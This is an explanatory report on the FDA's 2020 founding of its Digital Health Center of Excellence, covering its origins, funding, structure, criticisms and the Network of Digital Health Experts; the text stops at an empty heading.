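# The Founding of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence in 2020

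## What did the FDA have for digital health before the center?

The Digital Health Center of Excellence (DHCoE) is an office of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that advises and coordinates on medical software, wearable sensors, artificial intelligence in medical devices, and device cybersecurity. The FDA announced it on 22 September 2020 (Gowda, 2020) and housed it in the Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH), which regulates medical devices. Lenz (2020) wrote in *FDA Launches Digital Health Center of Excellence* that it had grown out of CDRH's Digital Health Program and appeared to give existing work a new organization.

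### When software is a medical device

The FDA oversees medical devices as well as drugs, vaccines, most food, cosmetics and tobacco. US law defines a device mainly by its purpose. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, and it does not do so chiefly through chemical action, as a drug does. Bandages and pacemakers fit the definition, and so does some software. The code inside an infusion pump counts as part of the pump. Other programs serve a medical purpose on their own, such as marking a suspected bleed on a brain scan, and regulators call these software as a medical device (SaMD).

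The FDA can regulate part of a consumer product as a medical device without regulating the rest. In September 2018, it authorized two medical apps for the Apple Watch intended to identify possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Gottlieb (2018), then the agency's commissioner, explained in *FDA Budget Matters* that the FDA reviewed the apps as devices but did not review the watch or its built-in heart sensor, which remained general-purpose hardware.

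Premarket review is the FDA's examination of a device before anyone may sell it, and the FDA examines riskier devices more closely. Many simple devices need no review. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker files a 510(k), named after a section of the law, to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with evidence from clinical studies.

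These reviews take months. Device makers pay the FDA user fees under agreements that Congress renews every five years, and in return the agency commits to performance goals. The fourth agreement, MDUFA IV (after the Medical Device User Fee Amendments), covered fiscal years 2018 to 2022, which ran from October 2017 through September 2022. FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2018 Through 2022* (2016), the commitment letter for that agreement, sets an average goal for a 510(k) decision that starts at 124 calendar days and falls to 108. For a PMA, the goal starts at 320 days and falls to 290.

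An implant may stay the same for years, but a software firm that releases an update every two weeks puts out eight versions in 124 days. An update needs a new filing only if the maker judges that the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Still, a developer who has to make that judgment every two weeks, and wait months whenever a filing is needed, has a reason to hold back improvements. The conflict is clearer with machine learning. Booz Allen Hamilton's *MDUFA IV Independent Assessment*, a 2021 consultant's report, describes a common understanding before 2019 that developers would lock their algorithms before filing. Locking an algorithm gave up one of the technology's main attractions, its capacity to improve with use. CDRH was working within a framework that Congress had written in 1976.

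### The Digital Health Program, 2010 to 2017

According to *FDA Announces Digital Health Center of Excellence to Advance Wearables* (2020), a notice from the Association of Clinical Research Professionals, Bakul Patel had led the FDA's digital health device work since 2010. He later became the center's first director.

Much of the FDA's early work on digital health was deciding where not to enforce its rules. The agency published a notice on mobile medical apps in 2011 and a final policy in 2013. Under that policy, it would enforce device rules on apps that turn a phone into a medical instrument or control a medical instrument, but generally not on low-risk apps, such as those that help patients keep track of a chronic condition. Under a 2016 policy, it would also not examine low-risk wellness products that promote fitness, sleep or weight control.

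Connected devices also brought a security problem, because an outsider may be able to interfere with them over a network. The FDA issued recommendations in 2014 on building security into new devices, and in 2016 on handling vulnerabilities in devices already in use.

The FDA also worked on digital health internationally. It chaired the software as a medical device (SaMD) working group of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national regulators write common principles. The group defined the term "software as a medical device" in 2013. In 2014 it published a scheme for sorting such software by risk, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the medical decision depends on the software's output. A program that decides the treatment of a critical illness falls in the highest risk category, and one that only informs the care of a minor complaint falls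 in the lowest. The group published papers on quality management in 2015 and clinical evaluation in 2017.

The FDA released the clinical evaluation paper as draft guidance in October 2016. In May 2017, Patel's staff were still working through about 1,400 comments on it, according to *FDA to Create Digital Health Unit* (Brennan, 2017). Much of the argument was about what scientific and clinical validation should mean for products that change so fast. Patel expected to cut the document from 46 pages to about 20. The FDA adopted the final version in December 2017.

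The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed certain software functions from the legal definition of a device. Patel told the same audience that some of the act's language had "put a wrinkle in our plans", and the agency had to revise several policies it had already published. It did not finish that round of revisions until September 2019.

Developers unsure which side of the boundary they were on could write to the FDA's digital health mailbox. The mailbox received more inquiries each year under the next user fee agreement. Booz Allen counted 592 in fiscal 2018, 637 in 2019 and 778 in 2020. Coordinators answered from a searchable library of earlier replies where they could, and passed harder cases to other offices or to a committee of senior CDRH officials.

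### A unit paid for by device makers

Until 2017 the program had no central unit with its own fee-funded positions. MDUFA IV supplied one. In the commitment letter, dated 2 December 2016, the FDA undertook to set up "a central digital health unit" in the office of CDRH's director, to ensure "proper coordination and consistency across the Agency". It gave the unit three tasks:

- to develop technical experts in software and digital health who could assist with premarket submissions for SaMD, software inside devices, devices that exchange data with one another, and other novel digital technology;
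- to use those experts on such submissions "as appropriate or when requested by the manufacturer";
- to build metrics with which the FDA could track and report how long digital health reviews took.

The letter also barred the FDA from reassigning existing reviewers to the unit. Specialists in cardiac devices, for example, would stay in their review divisions, and the unit would advise them. The DHCoE kept this separation between advising on a product and deciding on it.

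Since the unit could not take staff from the review divisions, it had to hire. Health Data Management's *FDA to create centralized digital health unit* reported in 2017 that the unit would have 13 full-time positions, funded from 1 October that year, and that Patel planned to recruit from the private sector. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises device companies, welcomed the news. He said that industry had wanted such an office for years and that an advisory group set up under the FDA Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 had recommended one. But he doubted that the agency could fill the posts, because salaries in fields such as machine learning were "sky-high". He doubted even more that it could keep the people it hired, because a young engineer who had learned how the FDA works would be very valuable to a device company. Patel agreed that recruiting would be difficult and hoped that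 the agency's mission would attract candidates.

The unit was also part of a wider program, the Digital Health Innovation Action Plan, which CDRH published on 27 July 2017. Under the plan, the FDA would issue guidance on the software provisions of the Cures Act, build expertise in the new digital health unit, and start the Software Precertification Pilot Program (Pre-Cert), which would test assessing developers first so that their products could get lighter review. Gottlieb (2017), in *FDA Announces New Steps to Empower Consumers and Advance Digital Healthcare*, conceded that the traditional approach to devices was "not well suited" to products with continual updates. Only Pre-Cert was meant to change that approach. The guidance would clarify existing boundaries, and hiring for the unit would help the FDA apply existing procedures with more knowledge.

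MDUFA IV required an outside assessment of how well the FDA had kept its commitments, and Booz Allen delivered it in 2021. The firm found that the agency had met all but one of its digital health commitments and that the program's policy and regulatory support went beyond what the agreement required, though the details are more mixed.

An FDA spokesperson had hoped in 2017 to have the new staff in place during fiscal 2018, but CDRH spread the positions over four years. It filled all seven allocated for fiscal 2018 and 2019, then eight of ten in fiscal 2020, and was aiming for 13 by the end of fiscal 2021. Fiscal 2020 ended eight days after the DHCoE's launch, so the center opened with about eight of the 13 specialists that device makers had agreed to fund. Booz Allen said hiring was difficult because the private sector paid more and many of the people CDRH wanted lived in technology hubs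 far from Washington. Thompson had been at least partly right about recruitment, but his worry about retention is harder to judge from a count of filled posts. The unit supplemented its staff with three entrepreneurs in residence from 2018 and two Presidential Innovation Fellows, who came to government on temporary terms.

When CDRH reorganized in 2019, the unit became the Division of Digital Health and moved from the director's office, where the commitment letter had put it, to a new office for partnerships and technology. Booz Allen recorded the move without objection.

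Reviewers and manufacturers requested 34 formal consultations with the experts in fiscal 2018, 42 in 2019 and 44 in 2020. By October 2020 CDRH had received roughly 4,400 submissions containing digital health technology under the agreement, or about 37 for every formal consultation. These counts exclude the informal help staff also gave. The FDA's internal analysis found that digital health submissions took about as long as comparable submissions for other devices. That finding eases any concern that software would slow down reviews, but it is a modest result for an agreement that promised to "streamline and align" review with software lifecycles.

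The exception was a guidance document on what a premarket submission should contain when a device includes software. The FDA had promised a revised draft by the end of fiscal 2019 but still had not published it when Booz Allen reported about two years later, leaving developers with a version from 2005. It had delivered another promised document, on when a software change requires a new 510(k), in October 2017. When it announced the assessment, the FDA said it intended to issue the overdue draft during 2021 and mentioned the strain of COVID-19 on its staff, although the deadline had passed before the pandemic began.

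### The proposal for a center of excellence

The idea of a larger body came up only months after the unit's funding began. On 13 February 2018, Gottlieb set out plans for one as part of the fiscal 2019 budget request, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA wants to launch a Center of Excellence on Digital Health*.

Gottlieb's proposed center would regulate software in a new way, which Brennan (2018) described in *Gottlieb Outlines FY 2019 Budget Goals*. An outside certifier would examine how a company designs, tests and maintains its software. A company that passed could sell its lower-risk products without premarket review and its higher-risk products after a streamlined review. The FDA would decide which certifiers to trust, and would rely more on data collected after products went on sale. The plan would expand Pre-Cert and have third parties do some of the inspecting.

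Inside Health Policy reported a $70 million request to create the center. However, FDA's *Executive Summary* of the fiscal 2019 budget assigns the $70 million to the whole digital health initiative, which also included the new regulatory model and improvements in information technology.

Gottlieb returned to the subject in *FDA Budget Matters* on 26 September 2018 and gave the center four functions. It would advance the precertification model and "explore" building a capacity to evaluate third-party certifiers, which the budget document had promised to build. It would also create a cybersecurity unit to help review both software and traditional hardware devices, and establish a public-private body of experts from several fields to assess vulnerabilities and incidents and advise the FDA and industry on remedies. CDRH's small advisory unit had no staff to take on the last two functions.

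Congress funded only part of the request. In May 2018 the House committee's bill contained $40 million for the initiative and the Senate committee's bill contained no new money, according to the Alliance for Stronger FDA's *FY 19 Funding* (2018). The Congressional Research Service's *Agriculture and Related Agencies* dates the final law to 15 February 2019, more than four months into the fiscal year and after a 34-day partial government shutdown. The FDA's operating plan shows that the agency received an increase of $25.0 million for "Growth and Transformation of Digital Health", a little over a third of the request. That heading covers more than the center, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on what the center could have drawn from that line.

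The fiscal 2020 request made the center's share even less clear. The administration proposed $55 million under a heading about device safety, cybersecurity, review and innovation. The FDA (2019) told a Senate subcommittee on 28 March 2019 that the money would build an integrated system for managing information about devices throughout their life and also "build out our digital health program". An agency spokesperson confirmed to the trade publication MedTech Dive that the line referred only in part to the center. The same report put the proposal at $30 million above the level enacted for digital health in 2019, so not all of the $55 million would have been new money.

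Congress settled the fiscal 2020 budget in December 2019. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Will FDA's Budget and Drug Approval Momentum Continue Past 2020?* puts the increase for all FDA medical product programs at $48.9 million. Drugs, biological products and devices had to share that sum, and the $30 million increase sought for devices alone would have taken more than half of it. In March 2020 a new commissioner, Stephen Hahn, asked for a further $18 million under the same device heading for fiscal 2021, according to his testimony (Hahn, 2020). That fiscal year began nine days after the DHCoE's launch, so the request could not have paid for the founding. The $25 million of 2019 is the only clearly identifiable digital health appropriation behind the founding.

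The description of the center changed as the money shrank. Gottlieb left the FDA in early April 2019. On 24 April Patel spoke at a conference on device standards, and Mulero (2019) reported his remarks in *Digital Health*. Patel said that there were "lots of details to be ironed out" and that the center would arrive in the next few months or the next few years. It would start in CDRH and extend over time to the FDA's other centers, some of which had done less with digital health. He said the aim was less to centralize resources than to work on "connecting the dots, providing knowledge" and make sure that the centers shared what they knew.

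Precertification was still on the list, and some in the audience were impatient that it had not moved beyond a pilot. Letting certified companies skip premarket review was a larger step than creating a coordinating body, and Booz Allen noted in 2021 that the FDA was still working out what legal authority it would need. The FDA could start a coordinating body on its own, with the staff and powers it already had, and it did so seventeen months after Patel spoke.

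## What did the FDA launch in September 2020, and how was it organized?

The FDA announced the center on 22 September 2020 and built it mostly from existing staff and programs. Patel, the new director, already ran CDRH's Division of Digital Health and kept that post.

The release covered mobile health devices, software as a medical device (SaMD), wearables that serve as medical devices, and technologies for studying medical products. Because those products include drugs, the Digital Health Center of Excellence had a wider subject than CDRH, the FDA device center it belonged to. For example, a drug company might put wrist sensors on patients in a trial to measure how well they sleep, then submit the data as evidence for a new sleeping pill. The FDA's drug center, not CDRH, would judge that evidence.

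FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn said the agency wanted the newest digital health technologies to be "rapidly developed and reviewed in the U.S." He expected them to help people make decisions about their own health, catch life-threatening diseases early and manage chronic conditions outside the clinic. Jeff Shuren, the director of CDRH, described the center more modestly, as part of the "planned evolution" of the digital health program, meant to amplify existing work. Shuren's account more accurately describes what changed that day. The FDA acknowledged that many aspects of the center were "still under development".

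The agency was also still advertising for software and machine learning engineers, security researchers, designers and product managers, according to Muoio in *FDA establishes Digital Health Center of Excellence*. Bradley Merrill Thompson, the device lawyer who had doubted in 2017 that the FDA could hire such people, told Muoio he was cautiously optimistic. He thought a reorganization could bring digital health more money and attention, but found it hard to judge the agency's commitment from an announcement and a website.

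### The goal, the objectives and the outcomes

The center's stated goal was to "empower stakeholders" to improve health care through responsible, high-quality digital innovation. The stakeholders included patients, developers, doctors, researchers, insurers, foreign regulators and the FDA's own staff. The center's three objectives were to connect people through partnerships, to share knowledge, and to innovate in regulation so that oversight would be "efficient and least burdensome".

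FDA's *Digital Health Center of Excellence Services* gives examples of connecting, sharing, and innovating. Connecting included working with a group of public and private organizations on eye imaging. Sharing included training FDA staff and explaining plainly what counts as software as a medical device (SaMD). Innovating meant developing new ways to review products.

The FDA also listed six outcomes that it anticipated. They are abstract as written, but each has a practical meaning:

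- **Better science and evidence.** Researchers and regulators would work out, for example, how to show that a phone reliably measures the tremor of a patient with Parkinson's disease.
- **Efficient access to expertise.** A reviewer who knows cardiology but not machine learning could quickly find someone who does.
- **Alignment with other countries and with industry standards.** A company could use more of the same evidence in the United States and abroad.
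- **Greater awareness of trends.** FDA staff would learn about a new technology before the first application arrived.
- **Consistent application of policy.** Two similar apps would face the same questions even if different offices reviewed them.
- **A "reimagined" framework for regulating devices.** The FDA would change the review system itself to suit software, as it was trying to do with Pre-Cert.

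The FDA could pursue most of these with its existing powers, but it expected to need new authority from Congress to rebuild the review system. The agency set no targets for the outcomes. A year later, Patel (2021), in *FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence*, presented three-year goals with "measurable objectives", but the objectives on the slide contain no figures. One of them, to "forge new and fortify existing external partnerships", could be met by almost any work on partnerships.

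"Least burdensome" is a legal term that Congress added to device law in 1997. When the FDA asks a company for evidence, it must consider the least burdensome way for the company to show what the law requires. The FDA's 2019 guidance defines this as the minimum information needed to answer the regulatory question, obtained in the most efficient way and at the right time. For example, if a test on stored images can show that an updated program for analyzing X-rays is as accurate as the old version, the FDA should not ask for a new clinical trial. The product must still meet the same standard of safety and effectiveness.

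A reader could take the phrase as an offer of lighter scrutiny, and the FDA's wording on this point varied. In a launch-day notice that TechNation reposted, the objective about innovation ends with "while meeting FDA standards". The main release has no such clause, although it places the center's work within the FDA's regulatory role. At a public session on 12 November, Patel (2020), in *Digital Health Center of Excellence (DHCoE) Listening Session*, added "standards of safety and effectiveness" to the goal and similar words to one of the outcomes. The FDA's *Digital Health Center of Excellence* page now uses "while meeting the FDA standards for safe and effective products", and an archived copy shows that this wording was in place by 2022.

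So the launch text did refer to standards, and the FDA specified them later. The clause is missing from FDA's *Digital Health Center of Excellence (DHCoE)* (2020), a set of slides headed July 2020. But the heading doesn't reliably date the text, because Patel's November slides have the same one, so the omission is weak evidence that the agency added the clause just before the launch. The wording had no legal effect, because the standards come from statute.

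### Dedicated staff and "virtual" resources

The slides headed July 2020, posted for a January 2021 meeting, describe the center's structure most fully. They divide its resources into "dedicated" staff, who worked for the center, and "virtual" resources, which were people and projects elsewhere in the FDA whose work the center would coordinate.

Patel explained the arrangement on 19 October, in FDA's *Digital Health Center of Excellence Listening Session #1* (2020). His division, which already gave technical and policy support and ran initiatives such as Pre-Cert, would also house the center's operations and connect them with digital health work in the rest of CDRH and the agency. He called the result a "virtual Center of Excellence". A security specialist in another office, for example, could contribute to the center without changing jobs. This made the center quick and cheap to set up,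 but it also made Patel dependent on people who answered to other managers.

The slides list ten functional areas:

| Area | What it included |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | Policy, work with foreign regulators, contact with outside groups |
| Medical device cybersecurity | Policy, work with foreign regulators, contact with outside groups |
| Regulatory review support | Daily help for review offices, training for reviewers |
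| Policy development | Guidance, answers to inquiries, help with submissions |
| Technology support | Wearables, software development practices, technical standards |
| Regulatory innovation | Pre-Cert, wearables, data exchange between devices, digital measures of health |
| Regulatory science | Digital pathology, data from patients, virtual reality |
| Advanced clinical studies | Computer simulation, evidence from everyday care |
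| Advanced manufacturing | Software for making devices, computer models of production |
| Operations and partnerships | Internal committees, outside collaborations |

That is a long list for a small center that was still hiring. Patel acknowledged at the November session that the center was "not going to solve everything" and that its resources would limit what it could do.

Two committees were meant to coordinate the parts of this structure. The Digital Health Steering Committee covered CDRH. On the slides, it gives "input" on policy, research, partnerships and possible future technologies. FDA's *About the Digital Health Center of Excellence* describes a stronger role, setting CDRH's digital health agenda. According to Patel's 2021 slides, CDRH created the committee in 2015 to apply policy consistently to novel submissions and identify where new policy was needed. The center later became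 its coordinator.

The other committee was new and would cover the whole FDA. It would advise the center, identify topics that several FDA centers had in common, and develop a shared research agenda. By November 2021, Patel was presenting a Digital Health Advisory Board made up of senior leaders from the FDA's centers, with subcommittees on artificial intelligence and digital health technology. He also listed a forum for CDRH's program directors. The board was there to advise and coordinate and, as Patel described it, had no power to settle disputes between centers.

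### Who decides on a product?

Suppose a small company new to health care has written a program that examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. The company does not know whether the FDA regulates such software, so it writes to the digital health mailbox, and staff explain which policies apply. Their informal answer helps the company plan, but does not allow it to sell the program.

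The company learns that its program is a device and files a 510(k), which goes to the CDRH office that reviews eye devices. The lead reviewer there understands how doctors diagnose diabetic eye disease, but is unsure whether the company tested the program on images other than those used to train it, and whether an intruder could change the results.

The reviewer asks the center for help, and a specialist gives an opinion on the software and security parts of the file. The company can also request this kind of help. If the case exposes a gap in policy, the Steering Committee can take up the general question. The review office, not the center, decides on the 510(k) after weighing the specialist's opinion with the clinical evidence and asking the company for anything missing.

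The division of labor was not obvious to outsiders. According to the FDA's (2020) transcript of the November session, the cardiologist Leslie Saxon asked whether the center would be advisory and how a company with a complicated product should approach it. Her example was a glucose sensor that the FDA had approved for diabetes and that a company now wanted to use to measure human performance. "What's the number I call?" she asked. Patel replied that "we will not be doing the review" and that the center would support the offices that did. He had said earlier in the session that the same rule would apply in the FDA's other centers. In his reply to Saxon, he did not say whom the company should call.

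There are good reasons to leave decisions with the review offices. One office sees the whole file, including the clinical evidence, and is accountable for the result. A second office with a vote could also slow reviews down. The drawback is that the center had to pursue consistency by persuasion. It could train reviewers, write policy and answer questions, but a reviewer who did not notice a software problem might never ask the center about it.

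### How the launch compared with the 2018 proposal

The center that opened was weaker than the one Gottlieb had proposed two years earlier. It took on precertification, the first of his four functions, but the FDA did not mention evaluating outside certifiers in its launch materials. Cybersecurity became a functional area for policy and cooperation, and the planned cybersecurity unit does not appear on the organization chart. The FDA also did not announce the proposed public-private body on security vulnerabilities. The Network of Digital Health Experts drew on outside specialists, but they advised FDA staff.

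Gottlieb and Shuren had also written, in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D*, that with a center the FDA "could commit additional resources" to helping developers, but the 2020 release did not mention a budget. The center's role at launch was much closer to the coordinating one that Patel had described in 2019, with more emphasis on training and on helping other parts of the agency.

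Thompson feared that much of the launch was an attempt to "sell" Pre-Cert to Congress, which would have to authorize the program. The timing gives this some support. The FDA had published an update on Pre-Cert on 14 September, eight days before the launch, and Mintz's *FDA Provides Update on Pre-Cert Program and Launches Digital Health Center* (2020) noted that the update mentioned the need for statutory authority. But Pre-Cert was one project within one of the ten functional areas, and the FDA had reasons to coordinate its digital health work whether or not Congress approved the program.

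### Gowda's criticisms

The most detailed early criticism came from Vrushab Gowda, a physician and lawyer who was then a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center. In *A New Step for the FDA in Regulating Digital Health Products*, he saw substantial promise in the Digital Health Center of Excellence but found three weaknesses when he compared it with the FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence.

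The FDA established the oncology center in January 2017. Cancer treatments include drugs, biological products and devices, so three FDA centers review them. The oncology center is separate from all three, and its director reports to the commissioner. It brings cancer specialists together with staff from the relevant center to review an application. Congress authorized it in the 21st Century Cures Act, and it received earmarked money through the national Cancer Moonshot program.

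Gowda's first complaint was that nobody could tell how the DHCoE related to the Division of Digital Health, which already did much of the same work under the same director. It was unclear whether the center replaced the division, sat inside it or existed beside it. Patel's remarks on 19 October largely resolve this for 2020. The division remained and ran the center's operations, while the center also drew on people outside the division. The November slides accordingly list Patel as director of both.

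The FDA records its official structure in its staff manual. *Staff Manual Guide 1251A.20* (2018) lists the Division of Digital Health as one of three divisions in CDRH's Office of Strategic Partnerships and Technology Innovation. In *Staff Manual Guide 1251.26a* (2023), the DHCoE is a formal unit of the same office and has three divisions of its own. The old division is not among them, so the center probably absorbed it. The change took effect on 8 August 2023, almost three years after the launch.

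Of the three new divisions, the Division of Digital Health Policy leads work on legislation, regulations and guidance, according to FDA's *Staff Manual Guide 1251.261* (2023). The Division of Digital Health Technology Assessment gives expert advice and develops new regulatory approaches, according to FDA's *Staff Manual Guide 1251.262* (2023). FDA's *Staff Manual Guide 1251.263* (2023) assigns partnerships, training and educational material to the Division of Digital Health Outreach. None of the three has authority to decide on a product, so the 2020 limit remained in place after the reorganization.

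Gowda also criticized the DHCoE, with good reason, for having no statute behind it and no clear source of money. The center could draw on user fees and general appropriations, but Congress had not created it or reserved funds for it by name. Gowda suggested that an expanded Pre-Cert program might bring in money, while Mintz expected the FDA to raise the matter in the next user fee negotiations. The 2023 manual gave the center a firmer place in the agency, but that place depends on the approval of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and a later secretary could reorganize the center without asking Congress.

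Mintz's last objection was to the center's place inside CDRH, the FDA's device center, which he found "curious" because digital tools were also appearing in drugs and drug trials. Companies often regarded the device center as less conservative than the drug and biologics centers, and Mintz asked who would arbitrate if the centers disagreed about a digital product.

In October, a caller from a drug company asked Shuren how the center could harmonize policy across the FDA when it reported to him and not to the commissioner. Shuren pointed to the planned advisory group and said that regular contact would make the centers more consistent over time. The caller, not fully satisfied, said that CDRH had a coherent policy but that in dealings with the other centers "it stops with CDRH", even when the company was developing a device of its own.

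Amy Abernethy, the FDA's principal deputy commissioner, described the same problem at the November session. She said digital health at the agency "largely lives in a series of distinct islands", and she hoped the center would organize them into something like a federation. Her support mattered because she worked above any one center, but Mintz had already warned that a new administration might cut short her time at the FDA.

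Starting in CDRH was practical because it had the most experience with medical software and made most of the regulatory decisions about it. Gowda had also complained that the FDA had announced no formal group to work across its centers. The advisory board partly addressed that complaint, but unlike the oncology center's teams, its members did not review individual applications together.

In 2018, the DHCoE's parent office provided leadership on digital health "for the Center", meaning CDRH. The 2023 manual formally widened that role, with the DHCoE providing leadership for the whole FDA. But the DHCoE remained a unit within an office within CDRH, so if the drug center rejected its advice, only someone higher up could settle the matter.

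## How does the Network of Digital Health Experts work?

The Network of Digital Health Experts is a pool of outside specialists whom FDA staff can consult by teleconference when nobody inside the agency has the answer. It grew out of an older CDRH program, the Network of Experts. The DHCoE's own specialists could help with many software questions, but they were too few to know every kind of sensor, algorithm and wireless link.

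### The older Network of Experts

In 2009, a CDRH task force began looking for ways to bring new science into the device center's decisions more quickly, which led to a plan to use more outside expertise. In October 2011, the agency asked for comments on two draft procedures for a network of experts, according to FDA's *Standard Operating Procedures for Network of Experts* (2011). CDRH had more than 800 scientists, engineers and clinicians, but considered it unrealistic to expect them to cover every new field.

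CDRH could already consult outside experts by holding an advisory panel meeting or giving one to three consultants a "homework assignment", a set of questions to answer in writing. Either typically took three months to arrange. FDA's *Network of Experts*, the draft procedure for using the new program, aimed to put staff in touch with a suitable expert within two weeks.

The FDA planned to find these experts through professional societies. A staff member would describe the problem in no more than two pages, and a branch chief would have three days to approve the request. A coordinator would then send the request to societies with relevant members. Within a week, the societies would return names, CVs and conflict-of-interest forms, and the staff member would choose whom to call. The societies would not address the problem themselves.

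CDRH preferred to partner with scientific and professional organizations that did not exist mainly to lobby or promote an industry, according to FDA's companion *Network of Experts* procedure on enrollment. The center valued input from patient and consumer advocacy groups but thought they were unlikely to suit the program.

The network started in 2012 as a pilot with three partners. CDRH then made it permanent, as The Gray Sheet's *FDA Expands Network Of Experts After Successful Pilot* reported, and the FDA's drug center began using it in 2017. FDA's *Network of Experts Program* page gives the current number of partners as "over 100" but lists 150. Most are medical societies, such as the American College of Cardiology. The FDA counts their members as "hundreds of thousands of potential experts", which is the number of people it could try to reach, whether or not they have agreed to help.

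### A permanent pool for digital health

Under the older procedure, each question starts a new search. With a permanent pool, the FDA can vet experts in advance, and staff can look through their CVs as soon as a question comes up. This is especially useful in digital health, where a reviewer may not know which society to ask. A question about how to trick an image-reading algorithm, for example, does not belong to any one medical specialty.

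The FDA was recruiting before it launched the center. ISOQOL's *Network of Experts in Digital Health (“NoDEx”)*, a notice posted by the International Society for Quality of Life Research, describes the center as "soon to be established". The notice and the FDA's current page both cover eight subject areas:

- artificial intelligence;
- physiologic sensors, wearables and other connected medical devices;
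- digital therapeutics, or software that treats a condition;
- software engineering;
- real-world evidence, which comes from everyday care and daily life;
- mobile networks and wireless communication;
- cybersecurity;
- digital biomarkers, or signs of health and disease that a digital device measures, such as walking speed.

Only the notice breaks these areas into topics. It lists nine for artificial intelligence, including the analysis of medical images, software that processes written language, the design of neural networks, and shared data sets for machine learning. Others concern whether a system is biased, whether anyone can explain its results, and how attackers might fool it. Another is "continuously adaptive systems", which keep changing after release. Few reviewers would have had much experience with these, because developers usually submitted locked algorithms.

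The new digital health pool consisted of individual specialists who belonged to the partner societies of the older Network of Experts, which continued to cover all kinds of devices. Early coverage did not clearly distinguish the two. Oakes (2020), reporting the launch for the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), wrote that the Network of Experts had been "formalized into" a permanent pool, which could lead readers to conclude that the partner societies now formed a standing body on digital health.

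The Digital Medicine Society, whose members include engineers, clinicians, ethicists and security researchers, announced on 10 November 2020 that it had joined the FDA's network. Digital Medicine Society's *DiMe Joins FDA’s Network of Experts* (2020) refers to the older, general network. Joining allowed the society's members to apply to the digital pool but did not automatically place them in it. That mattered for people such as security researchers, who might not belong to any of the medical societies on the list.

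### From a CV to a call

The FDA's current page, *Network of Digital Health Experts*, describes the basic procedure. A member of a partner organization emails the FDA a CV no more than six months old and names a field. Applicants should have recognized expertise, which they can show through published research, committee work or regular speaking engagements. They must also file a conflict-of-interest form. FDA staff can review the CVs and forms and request a teleconference with the experts they choose.

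The remaining details come from the pre-launch notice. The FDA would tell successful applicants within two months. Before a call, it would send experts the background and the questions, and they could accept or decline. A call would last an hour at most. The FDA would keep a transcript, which the expert could review and correct.

According to the ISOQOL notice, members should expect no more than three invitations a year, although the number could vary with need. The pool was permanent, but each member would stay for one year and could leave sooner. Conflict forms would be valid for six months, so anyone who served the full year would presumably have to file a second one.

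The current page does not repeat these figures, and CDRH may have changed them. The drug center's rules for the general network are similar, which makes a large change less likely. FDA's *CDER Network Of Experts* (2024) sets calls at 60 minutes, gives experts two weeks to correct the transcript and keeps conflict-of-interest forms valid for six months. The drug center does not pay its experts. CDRH does not pay its experts either, according to *FDA/CDRH Network of Experts*, a page from AECOS, a partner society of eye surgeons.

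### A hypothetical question about a wristband

Suppose a company files a 510(k) for a wristband that checks the wearer's pulse during sleep and warns of a possible irregular heartbeat. It takes a reading every five minutes, or 96 in an eight-hour night. The company tested it on 60 healthy people for two weeks and found one false alarm per thousand readings, out of about 80,000.

The reviewer knows a lot about heart rhythms but has two doubts about the numbers. With one false alarm per thousand readings and 96 readings a night, a healthy wearer would get about three false alarms a month, which is more often than the rate suggests. Also, the 80,000 readings came from only 60 people, so they are not independent. A few people with loose straps might account for most of the errors, and another group of 60 might include many more such people.

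The reviewer asks the center, but its specialists have not worked with this kind of data. The pre-launch notice lists "statistical issues related to continuous measurement" among the topics for wearables, so the reviewer looks for a pool member with that background. The reviewer's question is how, in general, researchers should estimate an error rate when each person contributes more than a thousand readings.

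The expert accepts the call and explains how to allow for differences between people as well as between readings. The expert's conflict form shows paid work for another sensor company. The reviewer can still use the advice and might call a second expert to check it.

Because the question is general, the reviewer does not have to name the company or share its data. Under the FDA's 2011 draft, sharing confidential data would require the company's written consent and a confidentiality agreement from the expert. The reviewer also could not ask whether the FDA should let the company sell the wristband. After the call, the reviewer asks the company to show how many false alarms each person had.

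### What the FDA gains and what the public cannot see

The FDA wants scientific views from these experts, not policy advice. On its page about the general network, it also rules out "opinions" and "recommendations". That cannot mean every kind of opinion, because the FDA's drug center asks experts for their "scientific or clinical opinion based on experience". In the wristband example, an expert could explain why 60 people are too few to give a reliable error rate. Whether the FDA should demand a larger study is a policy question, though the expert's explanation comes close to answering it.

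The format helps keep the advice individual. The drug center allows only one expert on each call and tells experts that they are not a "Federal Advisory Committee", which by law generally has to meet in public. CDRH's 2011 draft allowed several experts on a call but gave each a separate time to speak.

The network's main advantage is speed. Spending three months arranging a panel would use up most of the FDA's 108-day goal for an average 510(k), while two weeks would leave the reviewer time to use the experts' answer. But two weeks was a target in a draft, and the FDA has not published figures showing how often it meets that target.

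Outsiders cannot easily check the experts' advice. According to the recruitment notice, the FDA would not publish CVs or conflict-of-interest forms, and a conflict would not keep an expert out of the pool or off a call. The forms were "for informational purposes only". A good argument for allowing conflicts is that the people who understand a new technology best have often worked for the companies developing it, and a strict ban could exclude many of them. However, the public has to trust that staff read the forms and allow for any bias.

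Another weakness is that an expert who files the form on joining the pool cannot disclose an interest in a product that comes up four months later. The FDA's 2011 draft dealt with this by matching the form to each question and requiring a stricter check for questions about a specific product. CDRH may still do this for the digital pool, but neither the notice nor the current page mentions a second check.

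The calls may not stay secret. Under the 2011 draft, notes from a call about a pending application become part of the official record of that decision. The drug center warns experts that the FDA may release their names and transcripts under the Freedom of Information Act. That law also applies to CDRH, so someone might be able to obtain its transcripts, but they would first have to know or suspect that a call took place.

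It is also hard to tell how much the FDA uses the pool. The agency's pages on the two networks do not give the number of experts in the digital pool, the number of calls or the share of requests that experts decline. The FDA's *CDRH Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes the DHCoE's work that year without mentioning the pool. Booz Allen was able to count formal consultations with the FDA's internal experts, but there is no published count for outside experts.

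### The Digital Health Advisory Committee

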